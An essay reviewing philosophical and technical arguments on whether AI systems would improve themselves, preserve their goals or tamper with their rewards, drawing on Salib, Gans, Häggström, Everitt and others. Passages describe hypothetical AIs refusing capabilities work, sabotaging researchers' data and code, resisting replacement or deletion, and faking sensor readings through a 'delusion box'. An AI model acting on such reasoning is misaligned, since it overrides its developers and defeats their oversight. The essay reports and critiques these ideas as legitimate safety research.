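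Sharadin writes about resources, but the same question arises for reasoning. An AI with almost any goal would do better to reason well than not to reason at all. We can infer little from this about whether it would spend another week checking a plan it has already checked for a day. To predict that, we need to know how many mistakes remain after a day of checking, how serious they are, and what else the AI could do with the week.

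Sharadin also considers the view that an act promotes a goal by making the world more like the one the agent wants. On this view, an AI that wants to count the grains of sand on a beach promotes its goal with every grain it counts. Improving its memory first would not promote the goal, because that would not increase the number of grains counted. The view seems too narrow on its own as an account of instrumental reasons, since preparation is often the most useful thing an agent can do. Sharadin notes that its defenders usually combine it with probability, which brings back the problem of choosing an alternative.

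### How much can self-modification add?

Whether better reasoning is worth pursuing also depends on how much improvement is available. Sebastian Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, starts from Bostrom's model, in which

rate of growth in intelligence = effort spent on improvement ÷ resistance to improvement

Suppose the effort is 2I + 1, where I is the system's intelligence, so that a smarter system puts in more effort. If the resistance stays at 1, the system gains 21 units a year when I is 10 and 201 units a year when I is 100, so its intelligence grows exponentially. But improvements may get harder to find once the system has made the easy ones. If the resistance is I + 1, the system gains about 1.9 units a year when I is 10 and just under 2 when I is 100. It keeps improving, but never by more than 2 units a year.

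To see which case is more realistic, Benthall looks at prediction, which matters for almost every goal. He models a system that starts with a prior (the probabilities it has before it sees any evidence) and revises it as data come in. The system could make its calculations more accurate until they were perfect, and faster until it reached the limit of its hardware. It has no intelligent way to improve its prior, because any sound reason to prefer a different one would have to come from data. It can get better data only by interacting with the outside world. Benthall concludes that self-modification alone could not produce an intelligence explosion.

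Benthall admits that his argument is not decisive. A system may be far from the limit, and one that often miscalculates has a lot to gain from rewriting itself. A system could also acquire more hardware and data, although these may become harder to get as it grows. Benthall's model is more useful for showing which improvements a rational agent would pursue. If an agent is 99.9% sure of a false theory, faster hardware will only make it reach the same wrong conclusion sooner. It needs evidence, but its confidence gives it little reason to look for any.

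### Long plans and similar worlds

One reader of Gallow's draft objected that he compares complete plans, while the convergence thesis is about early steps. Gallow proves that, of any two complete plans, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. Even so, most of the best plans could begin with the same step. The reader proposed a test with a million steps, in which Sia could use one step to improve its technology and make all its later actions more powerful.

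A smaller version shows why this matters. Suppose Sia has ten moves to turn a dial to its favourite position, and each move can turn the dial by up to 1 unit. Sia can instead spend the first move on an upgrade that lets it turn the dial by up to 10 units on each of the other nine. It can reach positions up to 10 units away without the upgrade and up to 90 with it. If its favourite position is equally likely to be anywhere within those 90 units, Sia has an eight in nine chance of needing the upgrade. If Sia had only one move, the upgrade would be useless because no moves would be left to use it on, much as better planning is useless to an AI that only has to fetch some milk.

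This example assumes that Sia cares only about where the dial ends up. In Gallow's model, it may also care whether it used the upgrade, and we can't infer how much it likes one position from how much it likes the next. Another reader thought this unrealistic, since we should expect agents to value similar worlds similarly. The assumption seems to remove much of what makes something a means. An agent that wants only paperclips is indifferent between two worlds with the same number of paperclips, even if it improved its reasoning in just one of them. Gallow's distribution gives such exact ties a probability of zero, so a sample from it would never include the standard paperclip maximiser. Gallow distinguishes worlds this finely because a real agent might dislike interrupting its work to do something else, and he thinks we shouldn't assume otherwise. That is a fair reason to allow for such dislikes,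 but not to treat them as just as strong, on average, as the agent's interest in the result.

### Trained systems do not have random desires

Gallow knows that nobody builds an AI by picking its desires at random, and assumes random desires only to give Bostrom's argument a fair hearing. He thinks it reasonable to object that an AI trained for a task is more likely to want to perform that task than to want any of the countless alternatives. Even when training goes wrong, the resulting goal may be closely related to the intended one. Thorstad describes an agent that was supposed to learn to open chests with keys and also developed a goal of collecting keys. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests.

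We therefore can't use Gallow's percentages to predict how real systems will behave. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) argues that the safety concern remains after criticisms like his but needs different evidence, so the paper examines saved versions of a trained language model. Gallow calls for empirical work on which desires future AI systems are likely to have, if they have any.

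Training could make an AI more or less inclined to improve its reasoning. Developers might train it to leave its own code alone, or to finish tasks quickly without double-checking. But they also have a commercial reason to build systems that can carry out long and complicated projects, where better reasoning helps more than it does with errands. If the AI with the milk had to make a delivery every day, an hour spent on better planning would save as much time as it took after 60 trips. If an AI wanted as many paperclips as possible, for as long as possible, an early improvement in its reasoning would help with everything it did afterwards.

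Sharadin replies to the appeal to open-ended goals that someone would first need to show that superintelligent agents are likely to have them, since many possible goals are easy or modest. He adds that even an agent with an open-ended goal may do better by seeking moderate resources, because trying to acquire enormous ones is harder and can fail in more damaging ways. Applied to reasoning, this second reply gives an agent little reason to avoid checking a calculation, since a failed check rarely does much harm, but much more reason to avoid rewriting the system it thinks with, since a failure there could be much harder to repair.

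## Salib's argument that an AI will decline to improve itself

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the legal scholar Peter Salib (2024) argues that most AIs able to improve themselves would have very good reasons not to. An AI might want better reasoning and still refuse to rewrite itself, if the rewritten system could end up working against its present goal. This runs against the usual expectation, which MIRI states in the online material for *If Anyone Builds It*: "If AIs can improve themselves, they probably will." Salib first circulated the argument as a working paper in May 2023.

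People fear a more capable AI because it may have different goals from theirs and be better at achieving them. Salib observes that a less capable AI has the same reason to fear a more capable one, even one it built itself. (He uses words like "fear" as shorthand for how a goal-seeking system would act.) His premises are the ones people worried about AI already accept, above all that alignment (giving an AI the goals its maker intends) is hard. The forum post *If Alignment is Hard, then so is Self-Improvement* makes the same argument. Anyone who thinks humans can't safely build something smarter than themselves needs a reason to think an AI could.

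### Bending metal and casting it

Salib imagines a paperclip-making AI, AI1, that is considering whether to create a more capable successor, AI2. If AI1 builds AI2 as a separate system and tells it to collect the world's steel, AI2 may start dismantling the hardware that AI1 runs on. AI1 could try to switch AI2 off, but AI2 can't collect steel once it is off, so it has reason to destroy AI1 first.

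AI1 could instead give AI2 a copy of its own objective function, the formula that scores a system during training. AI1 seems to have an advantage over human makers here, because its objective function already exists as code, while human goals are vague and hard to write down. But if the function scores each system only on the paperclips it makes itself, AI2 would be a stronger competitor for the same metal. AI1 could avoid this by connecting both systems to a single function, so that they always get the same score.

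Salib thinks a shared function would fail too, because an AI need not want what its training rewarded. In goal misgeneralisation, a system learns to pursue something that happened to accompany the reward during training, as with the agent that came to collect keys for their own sake. Similarly, natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but people came to want food and sex, and learning about natural selection has not changed that. Suppose AI1 was rewarded in training for making paperclips, and always made them by bending metal. It may have come to value the bending. AI2, trained on the same function, may discover that casting paperclips is more efficient and come to value casting. AI2 is an improvement by the standard of the shared function but a disaster by AI1's, because it will use up metal that AI1 wants to bend.

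Salib expects misgeneralisation to be the normal result of training. Many goals correlate with the intended one, so a system is likely to learn one of the others first, and later training builds on it. A concrete goal is also easier to plan with, just as a person can plan her morning much more easily around food than around how many descendants she will have. Finally, developers discard systems they catch tampering with their own scores, which selects against any system that pursues the score directly.

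AI1 could avoid creating a rival by retraining itself on new data, but this could still replace its liking for bending with a liking for casting. AI1 has to judge that outcome by the goals it has when it decides, so it needs to pass on its current goal. Nobody has written that goal down. Current training methods spread it across billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. AI1 couldn't copy it out without first solving interpretability, the problem of working out what those numbers represent, which human researchers have not solved.

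An exact copy of AI1 needs no training and has the same goal as AI1. However, training normally rewards a system for what it does itself, since a reward for every paperclip made anywhere in the world would teach it very little. AI1 may therefore want to bend as much metal as possible itself, and each of a million copies would also want to do the bending itself. Salib adds that large groups, such as governments and companies, often behave in ways that do not match their members' goals. A reader of Salib's forum version suggested that AI1 could delete each copy after a short time or once it finished its task. This would limit how far the copies could drift, but a copy that wanted to keep bending metal might resist.

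Salib considers faster hardware a limited and fairly safe kind of improvement. To get it, AI1 would need to take many physical steps, perhaps including building a chip factory, which would give humans a chance to notice and intervene. He also suggests that speed could change an AI's priorities, citing Bostrom's point that a human mind running at enormous speed would find it hard to deal with slow physical objects. This seems the weakest part of his case, because although a machine that thought a thousand times faster might choose different methods, it is hard to see why speed alone would make it stop wanting to bend metal.

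### Gans's earlier model

The economist Joshua Gans (2017) had reached a similar conclusion in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, using a formal model in which any agent can seize everything held by weaker agents. Each human has some resources and a strength between 0 and 1. A new AI starts with a strength of 0 but can use resources to become stronger. If each further step uses 3 units of resources and lets it seize another 5, it will keep strengthening itself until nobody has anything left to take.

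Gans then adds two assumptions. An AI can improve itself only by using other AIs with specialised goals, and it can increase its power at full speed only through an AI that specialises in accumulating power. He proves that, under these assumptions, a paperclip AI will never switch on a power-accumulating AI. That AI would soon be the stronger of the two and would spend every resource on getting more power, so no paperclips would be made, whereas the paperclip AI can make at least some if it carries on as before.

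The paperclip AI would, however, switch on a research AI to find better ways of making paperclips. The research AI has no power, so the paperclip AI can withhold resources from it. The research AI won't switch on a power-accumulating AI either, because it too would lose its resources. Gans's paperclip AI therefore tries to know more and refuses only the improvement it could not control. This result depends on the model treating knowledge and power as separate. In reality, a research AI that learned how to break into computers or design new weapons would also have gained power.

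Gans argues that the paperclip AI would not solve its problem by giving the power-accumulating AI a better goal, such as getting resources and handing them over, because the new AI could never be certain its job was finished. Switching itself off would be irreversible, so it would have reason to stay on and gather more power in case someone needed it, using resources that could have gone into paperclips. He grants that his result would not hold if an AI could improve itself while committing itself to its original goal, and says his paper cannot settle whether this is possible. In a column for VoxEU, *AI and the paperclip problem*, he concludes that the greater risk is a human who deliberately gives an AI the goal of acquiring power.

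Gans published the paper in *AI & Society* in 2026. Salib calls it excellent but considers its assumptions highly debatable, because an AI might improve itself without building a specialist in power, and might learn to align what it builds. He tries to avoid these assumptions by letting his AI1 improve itself by any method and allowing that it may sooner or later learn to align a successor.

### Which ability comes first

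For Salib, whether an AI declines to improve itself depends on three abilities: improving itself, seeing the risk in doing so, and aligning the improved version with its present goals. An AI that can improve itself but does not see the risk will go ahead. One that sees the risk will wait until it can align a successor, and one that can already do that has nothing to wait for. The abilities could arrive in six orders:

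| Order of arrival | What the AI does | Apparent danger to humans |
|---|---|---|
| Improve, see risk, align | Improves for a while, then stops until it can align a successor | Moderate |
| Improve, align, see risk | Improves without stopping | High |
| See risk, improve, align | Waits until it can align a successor | Low |
| See risk, align, improve | Waits until it can do both | Low |
| Align, see risk, improve | Improves as soon as it can | High |
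| Align, improve, see risk | Improves as soon as it can | High |

Salib expects AIs to gain easier abilities first, and argues that recognizing the risk of self-improvement is easier than achieving self-improvement or alignment. An AI can recognize the risk if it knows that it has goals and that a more capable system might have different ones. To improve itself deliberately, it would need to know this and also be very good at machine-learning research. Alignment should be harder still, because there seem to be many more ways to build a capable AI with the wrong goals than with the right ones, so someone searching for the right way would probably find many of the wrong ones first. Salib also points out that most people can follow the argument for AI risk, only a few can improve on the best AI systems, and nobody has solved alignment. GPT-4, a leading language model when he wrote, could explain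 the risk but did not seem very good at machine-learning research.

Salib thinks the most likely order is that an AI sees the risk, then becomes able to improve itself, and only later learns to align a successor. He argues that the conditions that would make the dangerous-looking orders likely would also make them less dangerous. For example, alignment would usually come before self-improvement only if it were the easier problem. Humans can already improve AI, so in that case they would probably solve alignment soon. But this order could still be dangerous if a misaligned AI solved alignment before humans did, because it would align its successors with itself and not with humanity. Salib accepts that this could happen if humans built superhuman AIs directly.

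Salib's claim that an AI would see the risk before it could improve itself also needs more support. GPT-4 could explain why an AI might fear its successor, but this doesn't show that the explanation would affect its choices if someone asked it to design one. People often explain a danger correctly and then ignore it. An AI might also improve itself by trial and error, keeping whatever changes raised its score, without knowing that its goals could change. Salib thinks such accidental improvement would be less reliable than deliberate research. In the forum version, he also considers a narrow system that improves AI the way a chess engine plays chess, with no awareness of itself. He calls this extremely dangerous but doesn't count it as self-improvement, because humans would be directing the work.

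### A pause at human level

Salib thinks AIs will probably recognise the risk of improving themselves before they can solve alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time when AIs reach roughly human-level ability, "at least if AIs have their way." An AI at that level would be no better placed than humans to solve alignment, so humans would have a fair chance of solving it first. On a Lawfare podcast about the paper, he said more cautiously that if AIs see the risk first, the danger from repeated self-improvement should be somewhat lower than the standard story implies.

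Even if every AI would rather stop, each might keep improving itself for fear that the others would overtake it. Salib thinks AIs could avoid this race more easily than human companies and governments can. They might show each other their code to prove what they intend, and exact copies could predict one another's decisions. There would also be very few of them at first, and a single AI would not need to coordinate with anyone. He suggests that they might also stop humans from building better AIs, by corrupting researchers' data, adding bugs to their code or damaging their hardware. They would have an extra motive for this, since humans tend to stop running a model once they have a better one.

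*AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research*, a forum post written largely for future AI systems to read, urges them to coordinate in this way. One commenter reports a tabletop exercise in which the misaligned AIs refused to improve themselves rapidly because they doubted they could control the resulting superintelligences. The exercise shows that the reasoning can persuade people who imagine themselves in an AI's position, but it is weak evidence about what an AI would do.

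### Simple goals and safe changes

Critics reply that some AIs could solve the problem much more easily than humans can. A participant in *truepath's shortform* suggests that an AI with a simple goal might find alignment easier, and so improve itself quickly while an AI with humanity's complicated values had to hold back. If so, the AIs that held back would be the ones we have least reason to fear. Another participant asks how this fits with the premise that alignment is hard. Salib's example helps answer this. The goal "bend metal" is simple to state, but if training has spread it across billions of parameters, its simplicity does not help AI1 find it. An AI whose goal was written in one readable line of code would be in a much better position, and might even prove that a change was safe, which a later section discusses.

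Several readers of the forum version pointed out that an AI could improve itself without putting a new system in charge. It could learn more about the world, build better processors, or train narrow systems as tools. Salib replied that by self-improvement he means changes that might alter an AI's goals in unplanned ways. He agreed that some changes carry less risk, but expected them to bring smaller gains. This definition makes his claim easier to defend but less surprising, since we would expect an AI that wants to keep its goals to avoid changes that endanger them. The argument's importance therefore depends on how capable an AI could become through safe changes alone, which he does not estimate.

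Another reader proposed that an AI could change itself in small steps, check each one, and restore a backup if something went wrong. Salib answered that a version with new goals would want to keep them, so it would refuse to go back. That is a serious problem if the changed system controls the backup. It is less serious if AI1 stays in charge and changes only a copy, because AI1 still has its old goals and can reject the result. But AI1 would have to test something more capable than itself, which might behave well until the test was over. Human developers face the same difficulty, as we would expect from Salib's argument.

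A commenter on the post urging refusal thinks the analogy between humans and AIs fails here. An AI that matches the best human researchers could run and experiment on its own program, and might also have access to the process that produced it. The best available training methods would be the ones that had just produced this AI, so reusing them with small variations might well produce something similar. Humans have never had a method that reliably produces minds with human values. This advantage seems real, although Salib could reply that similar training can still turn a liking for bending into a liking for casting.

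### When a gamble is worth it

An AI can have reason to build a successor without being sure that the successor will share its goal. Suppose AI1 expects to make 100 million paperclips if it stays as it is. Its successor, AI2, would make 1,000 million if it shared AI1's goal and none if it didn't. If AI1 thinks there is a 50% chance that AI2 will share its goal, it can expect 500 million paperclips from building AI2, five times as many as from staying as it is. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible would build AI2 at any chance above 10%. If it saw no value in paperclips beyond 120 million, it would need a chance above 83%.

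Salib's argument still works here if AI1 can wait. Suppose some years of alignment research would raise the chance of success to 95%. Building AI2 afterwards would be worth 950 million, so AI1 should pause, as he predicts. But suppose AI1 sees only a 40% chance that its developers won't replace it before then. Waiting is then worth only 0.4 × 950 = 380 million, and AI1 does better to take the 50% gamble now. It should wait only if it has a better than 53% chance of surviving the delay.

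Many AIs may be unlikely to survive if they wait. Another commenter on the same post says that any model that regards replacement as death is on death row by default. Waiting would also be less attractive to an AI if a rival might build its own superintelligence. Salib responds that rival AIs could coordinate. This would help against other AIs, but the AIs would also have to stop their developers, and attempted sabotage might lead the developers to shut them down sooner.

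A short-sighted AI could gamble with even less hesitation. If AI1 cared only about the paperclips it made this week, and AI2 would help it this week but turn on it next month, creating AI2 would not be a mistake by AI1's own standard, because next month's loss wouldn't matter to it. Salib's argument therefore applies best to AIs with long-term goals and enough time to pursue them patiently.

### What developers would do about a refusal

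Developers may improve AIs regardless of what the AIs want. The post urging AIs to refuse concedes that companies could keep trying until a system complied, or punish refusals in training. One commenter adds that developers could use oversight techniques to keep an AI from secretly doing bad research. Salib predicts a plateau only if AIs get their way for this reason, and he warns that humans could waste the opportunity by pushing AI to superhuman levels themselves. Developers already use language models to help build new ones, as a later section describes. His argument is therefore a poor guide to how fast AI will progress, but it could still be right about what a capable AI would choose if it were free to decide.

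### Refusing to improve as care about error

If AI1 refused to improve itself for the reasons Salib gives, it would be avoiding a catastrophic error. A misaligned successor would cause an enormous loss by AI1's own standard and would not let AI1 undo it. To refuse on these grounds, AI1 has to look ahead, admit that it may be wrong about what it is building, and give up a large possible gain, all of which are part of good judgement. Salib's argument therefore counts against the prediction that an AI will improve itself whenever it can, but it supports the prediction that an AI will value careful reasoning as a means to its goals.

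The refusal would also give AI1 reason to find out, while it waited, what its own goals are and how training changes them, much as Omohundro expected a self-improving AI to study itself. It could also keep checking its calculations and collecting evidence. This assumes that AI1 wants to keep its present goals. The next section is about whether better reasoning might change them.

Overconfidence could defeat this caution. If AI1 is too sure that AI2 will share its goal, it will skip the research and build AI2. Such errors may be common. Another comment on the post urging refusal notes that AIs would be under pressure to believe whatever helped them get on with their research, including that their current alignment techniques would probably work on a successor. Having many cautious AIs would not remove the problem. If 100 AIs could each build a successor, and each independently had a 1% chance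 of wrongly concluding that it was safe, there would be about a 63% chance that at least one of them went ahead. The AIs could check one another's conclusions before any of them acted, but if they were copies of a single system, which Salib thinks would help them cooperate, they would probably all make the same mistake.

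## Whether better reasoning would change a paperclip maximiser's goal

Salib's AI refuses to improve itself because it wants to keep its present goal. Many people doubt that a superintelligence would want to keep the goal of making paperclips. They expect a machine that reasons better than any human to see eventually that the goal is pointless and choose a better one. If they are right, a misaligned superintelligence might correct itself, and good reasoning would be a threat to its original goal as well as a means to it.

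### Two meanings of intelligence

In 2021 the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon turned this hope into an objection to the standard argument that AI could destroy humanity. They reconstruct the argument from two premises, which the forum post *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?* also sets out. The first is that artificial superintelligence is possible and would be out of human control, and the second is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. Müller and Cannon object that "intelligence" means something different in each. To escape human control, a system would need general intelligence, meaning the full range of human cognitive abilities at or above our level. But the orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, or skill at reaching whatever goal one has. General intelligence includes the ability to think about ethics and which goals are worth having, so a system that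 had it might not stick with paperclips.

Müller and Cannon give the example of a superintelligence that wants to win at Go. Writers on AI risk readily imagine it working out that it can't win if someone switches it off, or that killing all humans would improve its chances, but not that killing all humans is bad. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can recognise what is relevant to its goal wouldn't also recognise that reflecting on the goal itself is relevant.

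The mathematician Olle Häggström answers Müller and Cannon in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its goals, since by definition it can do any kind of thinking that humans can. He also agrees that it would act on a revised goal, because an AI's goal is what it acts to bring about. But it might rarely reflect on its final goal, or it might reflect and keep it. Häggström leaves open how often it would reflect. Humans reflect on their lives more than other animals do, which might suggest that smarter minds reflect more, but he admits that this is a wild extrapolation.

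He is more confident about what would happen if the machine did reflect. Suppose it considers giving up paperclips to preserve ecosystems. It needs some standard for comparing the two goals, and it still wants paperclips. It will therefore choose the goal that would lead to more paperclips, which will nearly always be the one it already has.

The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why the machine couldn't use a more fundamental standard of value. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have had paperclips as its final goal, but something like "make paperclips until you find something worthier". This comes close to making goal stability true by definition, since we could say the same about any machine that changed its goal. Häggström later concedes that his answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that stable final goals are possible.

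His reply about the Go player avoids this problem. He distinguishes the ability to consider a claim from the ability to conclude that it is true. A superintelligence can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but its intelligence makes it less likely to believe that it is. The Go player might take "bad" to mean "leading to fewer wins". If killing all humans makes no difference to its wins, the claim that killing them is bad is then false, and a more intelligent player is less likely to believe it. If "bad" means "causing more suffering than pleasure", the player may well see that the claim is true, but it still needs a reason to care.

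### Whether moral knowledge would give it a reason

Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If they are right, a superintelligence might discover that turning people into paperclips is wrong. Häggström points out that stopping it would also require that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn the moral truth, and that learning it compels the agent to act accordingly. He calls the combination of these three claims the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He doubts that all three are true but does not rule it out, and he accepts that his argument about paperclips mostly fails if they are.

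The philosopher Leonard Dung examines this combination in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* Moral internalism is supposed to link moral knowledge to action. In its strong form, it is the view that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something has a reason or motivation to do it. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65% of metaethicists (philosophers who study the nature of morality) accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two views were independent, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the real share is probably lower.

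Even both views together would not guarantee a moral superintelligence. Dung asks us to consider an amoralist, who can write excellent ethics papers and give good moral advice but feels no motivation to follow it. Strong internalists allow that such people could exist, but say they aren't making genuine moral judgements when they call something wrong. They could say the same about a superintelligence that claims killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, so internalism doesn't rule out such a machine.

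Peter Railton offers a more empirical reason for hope. He suggests that the abilities to respond to evidence and to moral considerations may develop together, so a system without the second would also be worse at solving problems. Some of his evidence comes from cognitive deficits in psychopaths. Dung replies that this would make a superintelligence good at moral reasoning but not make it care about morality. That doesn't seem to follow, because responding to moral considerations could include being motivated by them. If so, we would need to find out whether training can produce one ability without the other.

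As some evidence, Dung notes that developers can use reinforcement learning to train a system to maximise almost any reward very well, even a pointless one. Some game-playing systems, for example, have learned to move in circles forever because this collected points. But these systems have narrow abilities, and Dung leaves open whether training on an arbitrary reward could produce the wide range of abilities a superintelligence would have.

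If moral knowledge would change the machine's goal, the machine might predict this. Suppose it expects to make 1 billion paperclips and thinks there is a 2% chance that studying ethics would persuade it to stop. Studying ethics would reduce its expected output by 20 million paperclips. Unless the study would increase output by more than that in some other way, such as by helping it predict humans, the machine would avoid it. A machine could therefore work hard to reason well about everything except whether its goal was worth pursuing. This strategy would fail if the machine learned enough to be persuaded before it recognised the danger.

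### Three ways to value the future

Häggström's argument assumes that a machine judges a change of goal by the goal it has now. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, show that this depends on how the agent values the future. In their model, an agent at each step chooses an ordinary act together with the utility function it will have at the next step. It values a plan at

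u₁ + γu₂ + γ²u₃ + …

where each u is a score between 0 and 1 for how things stand at that step, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later steps less weight. Everitt and colleagues then compare three kinds of agent:

- A hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then.
- An ignorant agent scores the future with its present utility function, but assumes it will go on choosing acts as it does now, whatever it does to itself.
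- A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but correctly predicts how its modified self would act.

Suppose the paperclip machine has two days left to work and can make 60 paperclips a day. It scores each day by the number of paperclips made, up to 100, and cares equally about both days. On the first day, it can type a command that replaces its goal with one that gives every day a score of 100. Typing the command takes no time, so it will make 60 paperclips that day either way. But with the new goal it would have no reason to work on the second day, so it would sit idle.

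| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of rewriting it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 60 + 60 = 120 | 100 + 100 = 200 | Rewrites it |
| Ignorant | 60 + 60 = 120 | 60 + 60 = 120 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 60 + 60 = 120 | 60 + 0 = 60 | Keeps it |

The hedonistic agent rewrites its goal because it expects to be completely satisfied afterwards. Everitt and colleagues prove that, by the agent's standard, no plan can do better than adopting a goal that gives every situation the highest score. If the highest score is 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.9, the total is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10.

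The ignorant agent doesn't want a new goal, but it sees no harm in one because it expects to keep making paperclips anyway. It might therefore rewrite itself by accident or damage its own circuits. Learning more about itself would not necessarily help. Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent could model self-modification accurately and still ignore it when calculating what to do.

For the realistic agent, they prove that if it starts out choosing the best acts by its original utility function, every later version of it will too. They admit that such agents perform well almost by definition, since performance here means satisfying the original utility function. But the proof rules out the agent drifting away from its goal through a series of changes that each looked acceptable. The result applies only to situations that the agent actually reaches, and it assumes that the agent knows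 exactly which of its acts will modify it and how.

All three agents could be equally good at maximising what they value, so better reasoning alone doesn't determine which of them an AI will resemble or what it will regard as a mistake. The realistic agent avoids the rewrite as a catastrophic error, while the hedonistic agent regards the same rewrite as a complete success. The ignorant agent would lose as much from the rewrite as the realistic one, but its calculation doesn't predict the loss.

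The realistic agent may keep its goal but still lose the accuracy of its beliefs. Everitt and colleagues note that an agent may need to explore, by trying actions that look worse than the best one it knows, to avoid getting stuck with a false picture of the world. A realistic agent might rewrite itself to remove any habit of exploring that its designers gave it, for the same reason that an overconfident agent would remove its own curiosity.

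### The delusion box

An agent can also leave its goal alone and tamper with the information it uses to judge success, which Everitt and colleagues call wireheading. They describe a chess-playing AI that would not rewrite its goal because doing so would make it win fewer games. Their theorem about realistic agents leaves open whether this AI would alter the chess program to give itself high rewards even when it was losing.

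In 2011, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau modelled an agent with a "delusion box", a device that lets it replace what it perceives with anything it likes. An agent that wants only to maximise its reward will use the box to show itself the highest reward at every step. Suppose the paperclip machine counts its paperclips with a camera and wants the count to be high. If making paperclips gives a count of 60 a day and a photograph of a full warehouse gives a count of 100, the machine will put the photograph in front of the camera. If it wants actual paperclips, the photograph is worse than useless, because it makes no paperclips and would hide any breakdown in the factory.

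Ring and Orseau also considered an agent that wants knowledge. It has no use for the box because it learns nothing from inputs it chose itself. In Everitt and colleagues' version, the agent's utility is 1 minus the probability it had given to what it has seen, so it scores highest when it sees something unexpected. This is one of the few formal agents that value finding things out for its own sake, although it wants to learn new things rather than avoid disasters.

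The machine with the photograph prefers a false reading, but it still needs to reason well about other things, because someone might cut off its power or take the photograph away. Ring and Orseau found that a reward-seeking agent with a delusion box would, in reasonable circumstances, behave like an agent whose only task is to survive. Such a machine would do best to falsify only the count and keep its other sensors accurate so that it could detect threats.

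*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) does not count wireheading as a change of goal. On this view, we were wrong about what the machine wanted. It wanted a high number in its counter, and making paperclips was only the best way it knew to get one. This seems a reasonable description, but it is easier to apply afterwards than in advance, since a machine that wants paperclips and one that wants a high count may behave identically until they can tamper with the counter.

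### The timing problem

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. They distinguish means-rationality (adopting suitable means to an end) from ends-rationality (choosing one's ends on the basis of reasons). Someone who spent her life efficiently counting blades of grass might be means-rational but not ends-rational. People who believe in instrumental convergence rely only on means-rationality, because they want their predictions to cover agents with any goal, however pointless.

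Suppose a paperclip maximiser plans to make a million paperclips on Tuesday, but drops the goal on Monday night and makes none. On Tuesday it isn't failing to pursue anything it wants, because it no longer wants paperclips. Southan and colleagues argue that when an agent abandons a goal, it does not in itself fail to take a required means to any goal it has, so means-rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. This is not a prediction that AIs will abandon their goals.

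The natural reply to the timing problem is that the machine made its decision on Monday, when it still wanted there to be paperclips on Tuesday. Keeping the goal was a means to getting them, like keeping its wire. Throwing away the wire on Monday night would have been a bad choice by the machine's own standard because the paperclips wouldn't get made, and dropping the goal has the same result. A defender of the timing problem could answer that the cases differ, because a machine without wire still wants paperclips on Tuesday and can't make them, whereas a machine without the goal isn't failing at anything.

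Who is right seems to depend on the goal. A smoker who wants cigarettes only for as long as she craves them can take a drug that ends the craving without acting against her own wishes. But a mother would refuse a drug that made her stop caring about her child, even if she knew she wouldn't mind afterwards, because she wants the child to be well and the drug would make that less likely. The usual paperclip maximiser is like the mother. It ranks its options by how many paperclips they will lead to, whether or not it will still want paperclips by then, so it chooses as the realistic agent does.

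But an AI's final goal could be more like the smoker's, and being good at choosing means would not prevent this. Such an AI would have no reason to check whether an upgrade would change its goal. The timing problem therefore shows that predictions about goal preservation depend on an assumption about the kind of goal an AI has. Salib's argument that an AI will fear its successor depends on this assumption. So does Gallow's result that Sia tends to keep its desires, because Sia judges the future by what it wants now.

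### When giving up a goal serves it

Even an agent that judges everything by its present goal will sometimes have reason to change that goal. Häggström imagines that a more powerful AI, which wants to preserve ecosystems, captures the paperclip machine and can read its source code. It orders the machine to adopt its own goal. If the machine refuses, the captor will destroy it and every paperclip it comes across. If the machine obeys, the captor will build and maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips. The machine calculates that obeying will lead to more paperclips, so it adopts the captor's goal.

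Häggström notes that this blackmail works under the two classical theories of rational choice, but apparently not under functional decision theory, a newer and more controversial theory intended partly to protect agents against it. The machine would therefore need to know which theory was correct before deciding whether to give in, and a wrong answer might lose it an enormous number of paperclips.

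Miller and colleagues give three conditions that probably cover most cases where an AI would want to change its goal. The AI must expect the change to serve its old goal, it must care how other agents treat it, and those agents must be able to observe its goal at least partly. For example, a paperclip AI might expect its programmers to switch it off. It could promise to look after them, but they would know it would have no reason to keep the promise once it was safe. Suppose that if it keeps its goal, it has a 10% chance of surviving to make 1 billion paperclips. If it visibly changes its goal to give equal weight to the programmers' wishes, it has a 90% chance of surviving to make 500 million. The change raises its expected output from 100 million to 450 million.

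Changing its goal could also help a paperclip maximiser bargain. If two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing, one that clearly hates getting less than $80 will probably get $80, unless the other has made the same change. A paperclip maximiser that expected to meet enemies could also make itself hate green paperclips. Its enemies would then make green paperclips to hurt it, which would serve its original goal of having more paperclips.

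Changing its own goal requires much foresight from an AI, since a series of sensible changes can end in disaster. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip AI and a thumbtack AI that form an alliance by agreeing to value the two products equally. They then meet a powerful AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens them with war unless they adopt its goal. Suppose war would leave them with 100 million paperclips and 100 million thumbtacks, while joining the third AI would give them 500 million thumbtacks and no paperclips. If each product counts for half, war is worth 100 million and joining is worth 250 million, so both join. The former paperclip AI agreed to both changes and now wants there to be no paperclips.

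This is a catastrophic error by the AI's original standard, although it made no mistake by the standard it had at each step. It could have prevented this by also making itself refuse any later change that conflicted with its original goal. But potential allies will be less willing to trust an AI whose old values can always overrule its new ones.

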